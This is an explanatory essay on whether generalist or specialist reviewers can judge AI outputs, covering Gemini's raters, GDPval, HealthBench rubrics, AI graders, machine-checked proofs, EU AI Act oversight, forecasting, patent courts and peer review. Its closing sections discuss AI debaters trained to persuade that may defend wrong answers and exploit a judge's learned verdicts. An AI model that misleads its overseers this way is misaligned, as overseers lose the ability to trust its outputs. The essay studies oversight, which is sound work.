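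A single overall rating mixes these qualities, so clear writing and extra detail can offset factual errors. A developer could instead have specialists reject inaccurate or unsafe answers, then have non-specialists choose among the rest for clarity and tone. Asking non-specialists to rate accuracy separately would probably not be enough, since it did not help Wu and Aji's crowdworkers.

Even judging clarity sometimes takes domain knowledge. One dietitian preferred an answer that said "milk" instead of "dairy" because it was more accurate, while a layperson might see only a difference in style. A psychologist praised a short answer partly because its reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a longer list of symptoms could have caused needless worry. A healthy volunteer might have preferred the longer answer. To evaluate answers for vulnerable people, a developer would need raters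 who resemble the intended readers, or specialists who know how those readers are likely to react.

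## Who reviews AI outputs in practice

In December 2024, Google defended its use of generalist raters by distinguishing between judging an answer's content and judging its style. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, described new instructions for the contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated Gemini's answers.

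### The instructions to Gemini's raters

Under the earlier guidelines, contractors were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

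Google replied that raters also give feedback on style, format and other factors. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

That is a fair defence of asking a layperson about formatting. Whether it works for a whole answer depends on how Google combines partial ratings. If a rater praises the layout and tone of an answer about drug interactions and leaves its accuracy unrated, a simple average makes the answer look excellent. The rater's note would help if Google then sent the answer to a pharmacologist, but neither the reported instructions nor Google's reply mentions such a step. Raters may also misread a part they think they understand. Ratings that Google uses only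 for measurement can still influence which versions of the model it keeps.

### Professionals who judge their own occupation

OpenAI used specialists for GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The company recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, pharmacists, mechanical engineers and film editors. Each needed at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those hired turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals reviewed each task at least three times.

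For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's. Nobody told them which was which, but they could sometimes guess because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two professionals agreed on 71 per cent of comparisons, about as often as the dietitians and psychologists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues. When OpenAI showed a second group of professionals the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23 per cent of their ratings.

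Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, OpenAI collected three outputs for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. Testing one model once therefore took roughly a year of one person's full-time work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens when a professional tries an AI system first, reviews the result, and redoes the task if it is not good enough. The expected time is

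M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time for the review, H is the time a professional needs to do the task unaided, and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 39 per cent. The total is 360 minutes, so a model that works 90 times as fast as a professional makes the whole process only 1.12 times as fast. With the weaker GPT-4o, the process takes longer than working without AI.

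The estimate assumes that the reviewer always recognises unsatisfactory work, which is optimistic given how often the professionals disagreed. It also leaves out the cost of rare disasters. The second group of professionals classed about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

GDPval is the clearest public example of a developer sending every output to a specialist in the right field. However, its tasks are self-contained and need little tacit knowledge, the know-how that professionals find hard to put into words. Outputs that depend on such knowledge are probably harder for an outsider to judge.

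### How a rubric stores a specialist's judgement

A developer can reuse specialists' work by having them write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain or avoid and assigns points to each item. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations and which 262 physicians across 60 countries helped build, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each conversation has its own physician-written criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. One criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

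An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned. Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question also gave 7 points for telling the patient to call their clinic and 5 for listing signs of dangerous bleeding. An answer that did both but lost 8 points for recommending a double dose would score (7 + 5 − 8)/12, or 33 per cent. An answer that only told the patient to call the clinic would score 7/12, or 58 per cent.

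A careful layperson can apply this rubric, because they only have to check whether the answer recommends a double dose, without needing to know why that is dangerous. The physician has already done the medical part of the work for every answer to that question.

Researchers without medical training can test medical answers against criteria written by physicians. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put HealthBench questions to Google Search and collected 3,474 AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Their coders had no clinical expertise, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 check the overviews against 41,180 criteria. The overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 per cent of the overviews made it.

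On 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681. An AI model applying a physician's rubric is thus about as consistent with a physician as a second physician is, but physicians disagree often enough that this is not a demanding standard.

### What a rubric misses

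A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. If an AI system supports its warfarin advice with an invented clinical trial, and no criterion mentions invented evidence, the answer loses no points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that such made-up statements, called hallucinations, expose blind spots in the rubrics used to evaluate medical AI. It compares rubrics written for one question with general ones for almost any question. A general criterion such as "the answer contains no false statements" would cover the invented trial, but the developer would again need a specialist, because whoever applies the criterion has to know which statements are false.

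Developers can at least test whether a rubric reflects its writer's opinion. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians read three to five AI-written notes about the same patient visit and picked the best and the worst before writing their criteria. An AI model then scored those two notes with the rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if

highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note

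across the scoring runs. If the best note scored 79, 84 and 80, and the worst 60, 71 and 65, the rubric would pass, because 71 is less than 79. This excludes rubrics that an automated scorer cannot apply consistently. It doesn't test how the rubric ranks the notes in between, or whether the clinician chose the right note as the best.

Rubrics can also reward length, as inattentive raters do, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work, by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The system card also describes the original HealthBench as close to its noise ceiling, where differences between leading models may reflect flaws in the test more than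 differences in quality. Specialists therefore have to keep writing new rubrics as models improve.

Physicians may be able to judge answers even from models that answer better than they do. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that physicians' own answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, although they had unlimited time and internet access. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0. Physicians helped create the test and its scoring, so they could evidently recognise a better answer than a colleague would write. Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI built the test, or from the advantage rubrics give to thorough answers.

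### From expert reviewers to AI graders

Once specialists have written rubrics or graded enough examples, an AI model can do the rest of the grading. OpenAI trained an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with professionals 66 per cent of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as less reliable than the experts and not a replacement for them.

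Other researchers have since replaced the professional graders with an AI judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses GDPval's tasks but has Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare the outputs. The judge is given the professionals' rubric, which the system under test does not see. No professional reviews the new outputs, so professional judgement enters only through the rubric and the human-made reference work.

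In medicine, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, an AI evaluator developed and tested using 9,217 scores that eleven physicians gave to answers by clinicians and AI models. PrecepTron's scores matched the physicians' about as well as the physicians' scores matched one another's. This supports using it on answers like those the physicians scored. If a later model made a new kind of mistake, a developer would need physicians to check whether PrecepTron detects it.

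Developers disclose much less about the people who rate outputs during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a short section on crowd workers, whom the company engages through data work platforms. These workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The section covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not the workers' qualifications or how Anthropic matches them to subjects. OpenAI has given one figure for medicine. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 of its models' responses, according to The Decoder.

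In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times in October 2026, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam argued that buyers of AI systems should ask for a record of human review, not just an assurance that it happened. Tallam wants the record to show who judged the outputs, their qualifications, whether they saw an AI system's suggestion first, and how often they disagreed. Researchers often omit such details too. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long AI-written texts, which found that more than half of the papers did not report whether their reviewers agreed.

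### The pay and supply of expert raters

Companies that recruit specialists for AI developers have grown quickly. The best known, Mercor, hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to write tests and rubrics (Fortune, 2025). It took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic (Mint, *Job seekers find a new source of income*). Even on Prolific, the platform where Shi and colleagues found their online raters, experts now make up 30 per cent of participants (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

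The table gives hourly rates in US dollars. Most come from advertisements, so actual earnings may be lower.

| Rater | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Dagens PS |
| Average Mercor expert | 111 | Dagens PS |
| Doctor | 110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyer | 60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | PYMNTS |
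| Software engineer | up to 120 | PYMNTS |

At these averages, the 1,980 hours that GDPval needed for one model would cost about $220,000 with Mercor's experts and $61,000 with ordinary AI trainers. A large developer can easily afford either sum for an occasional test. Paying specialists to compare millions of answers for training would cost far more, which helps explain why developers prefer to turn a limited number of expert judgements into rubrics and automated graders.

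High pay does not always attract enough specialists. Mercor's network includes more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS. Foody has a commercial interest in describing experts as scarce, but the high advertised pay rates also suggest a shortage.

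A developer who hires a specialist may not get a specialist's judgement. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. A developer who didn't notice would pay an expert's rate for an AI model's opinion and record it as independent human evidence.

Much of the experts' work is writing questions that the newest models get wrong, then correcting the answers. Dagens PS reports that this is becoming harder for Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve within two years, then gets the answer from the latest version of ChatGPT in half an hour.

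### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read them

Even specialists cannot keep up with some AI outputs in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The same day, it published new algorithms for multiplying integers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses these results. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a proof is slow to read even for the few people who know the problem best, because their existing knowledge covers less of it.

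The strain is visible at STOC, one of the field's leading conferences. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, while the public list of *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make all submissions public with the authors' names, and require a video for each in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

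The video gives reviewers some evidence that at least one person understands the proof, which they could once take for granted. The proof may still be wrong, since a person can clearly explain a flawed argument. Some theory faculty want a similar check in hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes their proposal that committees consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and test how well the candidate understands them.

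Computers can take over much of the reading. In a language such as Lean, an author writes every definition and proof step so precisely that a small program can check each inference. Fatigue and fluent writing don't affect its checks. The Unique Games proof has a Lean version, as does OpenAI's October proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the Lean version of the local smoothing proof was ready one day after the proof.

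This is an extreme case of narrowing a dispute to a leaf question. A specialist can spend their time on the final statement and the definitions it depends on, instead of following hundreds of pages of argument.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, but the statement is true only because no such numbers exist. Other mismatches come from a language's conventions. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Checking a statement therefore takes knowledge of both Lean and the mathematical field, since a mathematician may not notice that a statement means something else in Lean, and a Lean programmer may not notice that a definition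 differs from the usual one in the field.

Two formal statements can also both be correct and interesting but answer different questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A proof checker can confirm both theorems, but it takes someone who knows the subject to explain why mathematicians still wanted the second after they had the first.

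Nor can a checker decide whether a result matters. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One part concerns the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the running time must grow roughly as n², where n is the length of the list, and the new method reduces this to n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, the improvement is a factor of

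(10⁹)^0.0008 = 1.02,

or about 2 per cent, before counting any extra overhead. Somebody who wants faster software could ignore it. Theorists cannot, because they had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems have no much faster solution. A generalist could do the arithmetic but would probably not know about those arguments.

Few fields can use machine checking in this way, because judgements such as a radiologist's reading of a scan have no agreed formal version.

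### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or rank emergency patients by urgency. Article 14 requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

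Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a reviewer who notices a mistake but may not overrule the system may be unable to prevent harm.

Neither article requires a specialist in the subject of the output. The Act's introductory text describes competence mainly as AI literacy, or knowing how to use AI systems in an informed way. A company could therefore have a trained generalist oversee a system that screens job applications. In some uses, though, the duty to interpret outputs correctly probably requires domain knowledge. A hospital would struggle to argue that someone without clinical training can tell a sensible ranking of emergency patients from a dangerous one.

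The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

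Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and correctly confirms 90 per cent of true ones. If their errors are independent and both must agree, the share of false matches that pass falls from 10 to 1 per cent, and the share of true matches that pass falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Verifying separately keeps one reviewer from deferring to the other, but it helps less when the people being compared look so alike that both reviewers make the same mistake.

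The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In 2026 the EU agreed amendments that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. Both articles concern people who supervise a high-risk system in use, not contractors who rate a general chatbot's answers for its developer. The articles would therefore not have covered the instructions to Gemini's raters even if the duties had already applied.

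## What forecasting, courts and peer review show

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but it does not settle whether a person who judges one subject well will also judge another well. Forecasting tournaments, courts and scientific peer review provide older evidence on this, some of it from far more people and cases than the experiments on debate and critique.

### Political experts as forecasters

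In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts to give probabilities for future events, such as whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts were overconfident. Events they considered 90 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The experts predicted little better than well-read people from outside the field.

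Domain knowledge helped some forecasters and hurt others. Tetlock distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas, from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside it. Perhaps knowing more gave the hedgehogs more ways to defend their big idea. A developer who hires specialists by their qualifications could get either kind.

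Tetlock still considers political experts very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. In AI oversight, such experts might be more useful for writing leaf questions and rubrics than for giving the final verdict.

### What made some forecasters better

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a much larger tournament. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who forecast up to 199 events over two years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device. Their Brier scores averaged 0.30, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes would have scored 0.53. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every outcome, so for a yes-or-no question it is twice the one that Rahman and colleagues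 used.)

Some people were consistently better forecasters than others. After 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation. People who forecast well for one region of the world also tended to forecast well for others. This is much stronger evidence of a general ability to judge than any debate experiment has produced, and it suggests that a developer could find good judges with a fairly short test.

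Knowledge also mattered. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation between forecasters. The correlation was 0.30 for working in a team and 0.17 for taking a short training course in probability. Teamwork helped these forecasters, whereas online chats did not make debate judges more accurate in the study by Carro and colleagues. The forecasting teams had about 15 members, instructions on how to criticise one another constructively, and months to work together, while the chats lasted ten minutes at most.

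The tournament was easier for generalists than AI oversight would be. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, and on average they tried 121 of the 199, whereas Gemini's raters were told not to skip prompts outside their expertise. The questions also concerned world politics and economics, so knowledge that helped with one region may have helped with the next. Someone who moves from contract law to pharmacology can reuse much less of what they know.

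### From superforecasters to superjudges

Each year the tournament's winning research team put its top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. If their earlier scores had been due to luck, their later scores should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics.

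In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell base their idea of "superjudges" on these results. They note that the superforecasters' advantage came from particular methods and habits of thought, and that brief training still helped ordinary forecasters a year or two later. They hope similar research can find, train or assemble debate judges good enough that debaters can win only by being honest.

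Such a programme would have trouble scoring the judges. Every forecasting question eventually has an answer, and forecasters in the IARPA tournament saw their updated scores whenever a question closed. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions that have known answers. They also suggested picking out good judges without an answer key, for example by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had more time to think.

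World events also do not adapt to a forecaster's weaknesses. A debater trained on a superjudge's verdicts would learn them.

### Superforecasters against experts

There is little evidence that superforecasters beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found surprisingly few studies that compared the two. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30 per cent comes from a study that compared the analysts' prediction market with a statistical combination of forecasts from a much broader pool of volunteers. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

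A 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts offers a more direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. This supports the idea that a good generalist can match specialists in several fields.

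The overall tie hid opposite results in different fields, however. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups expected too little progress in AI, and there the experts were closer. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what actually happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For yes-or-no questions, those probabilities would give Brier scores of

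2 × (1 − 0.246)² = 1.14 and 2 × (1 − 0.097)² = 1.63.

Answering "50 per cent" would have scored 0.5, so the experts did badly and the superforecasters did worse.

In both cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, and this habit could explain both results. Expecting less change is usually sensible. Tetlock says that people tend to expect too much change in the short term, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. But in a field that is moving unusually fast, the same habit produces consistent errors. Generalists can carry such errors from one field to another along with their skill.

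### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found the same weakness. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

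Todd's mistakes show what domain knowledge was missing. Todd predicted that AI systems would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. In early 2025 Todd did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also underestimated the significance of small gains. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, but someone who does not know this sees only two percentage points.

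Specialists also made large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd's comparison also contains fewer independent tests than it seems to, because anyone who underestimated the overall pace of AI would have been wrong about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics.

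AI systems are now catching up with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. The company Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. In September, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Superjudges could still be useful, because a debate judge does not have to be better than the debaters. But a developer could not assume that a superjudge's unaided opinion is more accurate than the system's.

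### Generalist and specialist judges in patent cases

A judge who has to choose between opposing expert witnesses is in much the same position as the judge of an AI debate. Patent cases are the best-studied example. They often depend on chemistry or electronics, and most US judges who try them are trained only in law.

In *What's So Special About Patent Law?*, Goodman identifies two beliefs behind the demand for specialised patent courts: that judges without patent expertise cannot decide these cases well, and that judges can acquire the expertise by hearing many of them. Researchers can test both beliefs because people with very different backgrounds rule on the same issues, and a single court, the Federal Circuit, hears the appeals.

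Sipe (2018), in *Experts, Generalists, Laypeople -- and the Federal Circuit*, analysed more than 2,000 Federal Circuit orders and opinions on whether patents were valid. The court upheld jury findings most often, followed by those of administrative patent judges, who have scientific or technical expertise, and then those of ordinary district judges. How many patent cases a district judge had handled made no apparent difference. The jury result makes it harder to read the study as support for technical training and evidence against learning from experience.

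Jurors are unlikely to understand patents best, but appeal judges have to accept a jury's finding of fact if a reasonable jury could have reached it. They defer slightly less to a trial judge's findings of fact. They review administrative patent judges' findings of fact about as leniently as a jury's, and Sipe found that administrative patent judges had an advantage mainly on questions of fact. The rules for appeals may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of technical training.

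In 2011 Congress began a programme that tested the value of experience more directly, by sending more patent cases to judges in 14 selected district courts. Semet (2019), in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, examined more than 20,000 cases, including nearly 300 in which the Federal Circuit ruled on questions of patent law. Judges in the programme made different kinds of mistakes from other judges, but were no less likely to be overturned.

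Some evidence from abroad favours specialists. Gitter (2009), in *Should the United States Designate Specialist Patent Trial Judges?*, reports that the Federal Circuit reversed between a third and nearly half of district judges' decisions about what a patent's wording covers. Gitter compares this with reversals in England, which has specialised patent courts, and concludes that specialist judges would probably lower the American rate. The two countries' court procedures also differ, so specialisation may not explain the whole difference.

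### What reversal rates can measure

Reversal rates are a rough measure of accuracy. Above the Law (2021) points out that a judge may correctly apply a precedent that a higher court then overturns, and that appeal courts make mistakes too. Suppose the trial judge is right with probability a and the appeal court with probability c, independently of each other. The appeal court then reverses the judge with probability

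a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c.

If the appeal court is right 80 per cent of the time, raising the trial judge's accuracy from 70 to 85 per cent lowers the reversal rate only from 38 to 29 per cent. A study of 300 appeals, split equally between generalist and specialist judges, would more often than not find no statistically significant difference. Semet's result is therefore compatible with a large benefit from specialisation.

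Appeal judges may also defer to some trial judges more than others. Lemley and Miller studied district judges who had temporarily sat on the Federal Circuit. Appeal panels later reversed these judges' rulings on patent wording less often, apparently because of greater deference and not because the rulings had improved. A developer who measures reviewers by how often a senior reviewer overrules them could likewise mistake the senior reviewer's deference for better reviewing.

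### Capture and narrowness

Supporters of specialised courts expect the judges to build up relevant skills, an argument that Kesan and Ball (2011) discuss in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*. Critics fear that such judges will come to see everything from the viewpoint of their speciality. *Does familiarity breed contempt among judges deciding patent cases?* describes how the patent field could capture its own court, either because the court's importance depends on patents remaining important or because its judges spend much of their time with patent lawyers. Critics also worry about forum shopping, where plaintiffs choose the court most likely to favour them.

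Semet found that judges in the programme ruled for patent holders less often than other judges did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capture were strong. But the two groups heard different kinds of cases, so this does not rule out capture.

AI oversight has similar risks. A panel of surgeons might be too generous to answers that recommend surgery, a bias that a general practitioner would notice more easily. A developer could also forum-shop by continuing to hire the reviewers who rate its model highly.

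In other ways, courts give a generalist far more help than AI developers do. A trial judge may spend weeks on one dispute, hears lawyers question the witnesses, and must give reasons that a higher court can review. Expert witnesses can lose their reputations if they mislead the court, or go to prison if they lie under oath. Judges are also specialists in the law, even when they don't know the chemistry in a case. And an expert witness hasn't trained on thousands of the judge's earlier verdicts, as an AI debater may have.

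### Reviewers close to a research proposal

Scientific funding bodies face a similar choice between reviewers who know a topic well and reviewers with no stake in it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. It counted reviewers as close to an application if they had cited the applicant's earlier work. These reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their own area, but they also favoured applications from that area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding them might have led to worse decisions.

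In another study, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 142 researchers to evaluate 150 proposals at a leading research university, which produced 2,130 evaluations. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, which removed one reason for favouritism. A dislike of novelty could be a particular problem for specialists who review AI systems, since these systems sometimes solve problems in unfamiliar ways.

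Harsh specialists do less damage when they compare answers than when they score them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so a cardiologist who marks every answer about hearts two points too low still ranks them correctly. But if the developer releases only answers that score at least seven out of ten, a good answer may fail because a cardiologist scored it instead of a general practitioner. A specialist who favours one approach can still bias a comparison, because the two answers may recommend different treatments.

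Peer review is a less exact test of accuracy than forecasting. Li measured the quality of applications by the publications and citations that followed, which depend partly on the opinions of researchers in the same field. If those researchers share a mistaken belief, they may reward proposals based on it.

### The novice and the two experts

Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who studied how people acquire knowledge from one another, described the generalist's difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice has to decide which of them to believe. The novice cannot simply check their claims, because many of them are "esoteric", meaning that only someone with the relevant expertise can assess them. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the novice could use:

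- the experts' arguments and their replies to each other
- the opinions of other experts on the question
- other people's assessments of the two experts, including their qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past records.

Each becomes less useful, to varying degrees, when both experts are AI systems trained to persuade.

A novice who cannot follow two experts' arguments can still notice that one answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman regarded this as indirect evidence of expertise. It is weak evidence when the experts are AI systems and training has rewarded both for seeming to answer objections. The novice can still rely on what they can check directly, such as whether a document contains the sentence that a system quotes from it.

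Agreement among experts is useful only if they do not simply repeat one another. Suppose an expert supports a true claim 80 per cent of the time and a false one 40 per cent of the time. That expert's support doubles the odds that the claim is true, and the support of five such experts, if independent, multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32. If four of them always repeat the first, the support of all five only doubles the odds. Five copies of one AI model may come close to repeating one another in this way. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, argues more generally that the right response to two disagreeing experts depends on how their evidence is related. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is probably stronger evidence than agreement among copies but weaker than agreement among independent experts.

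Benchmark results and outside evaluations can take the place of qualifications. They let a novice draw on the knowledge specialists built into the tests. But they mostly measure what a system can do, and a highly capable system may also be very good at defending the wrong answer.

Knowing experts' interests helps a novice choose between them when those interests differ, as when a company pays one of two scientists. In a debate between AI systems, both have been trained to win, so the novice has the same reason to distrust each.

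Goldman thought past records might be the novice's best evidence, because esoteric claims can later become easy to check. A layperson cannot calculate the date of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the day an astronomer predicted one. AI systems can build far longer records than people, since a developer can give them thousands of test questions. If two different systems disagree without having been assigned sides, the novice can favour the one with the better record in that field. But in most debate experiments the debaters are copies of one model, so they have the same record. The novice then has to ask each debater for a new prediction that anyone can check, such as what a program will do with a certain input.

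Overseers also judge many disputes, whereas Goldman's novice faces only one. The blogger yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, argues that people who supervise experts gradually learn enough about the subject to ask better questions and miss fewer mistakes. The patent studies do not show that such experience makes judges more accurate, but the studies could have missed a moderate improvement. If experience does help, generalists benefit more slowly, because someone who divides 1,000 reviews equally among ten fields does only 100 in each.
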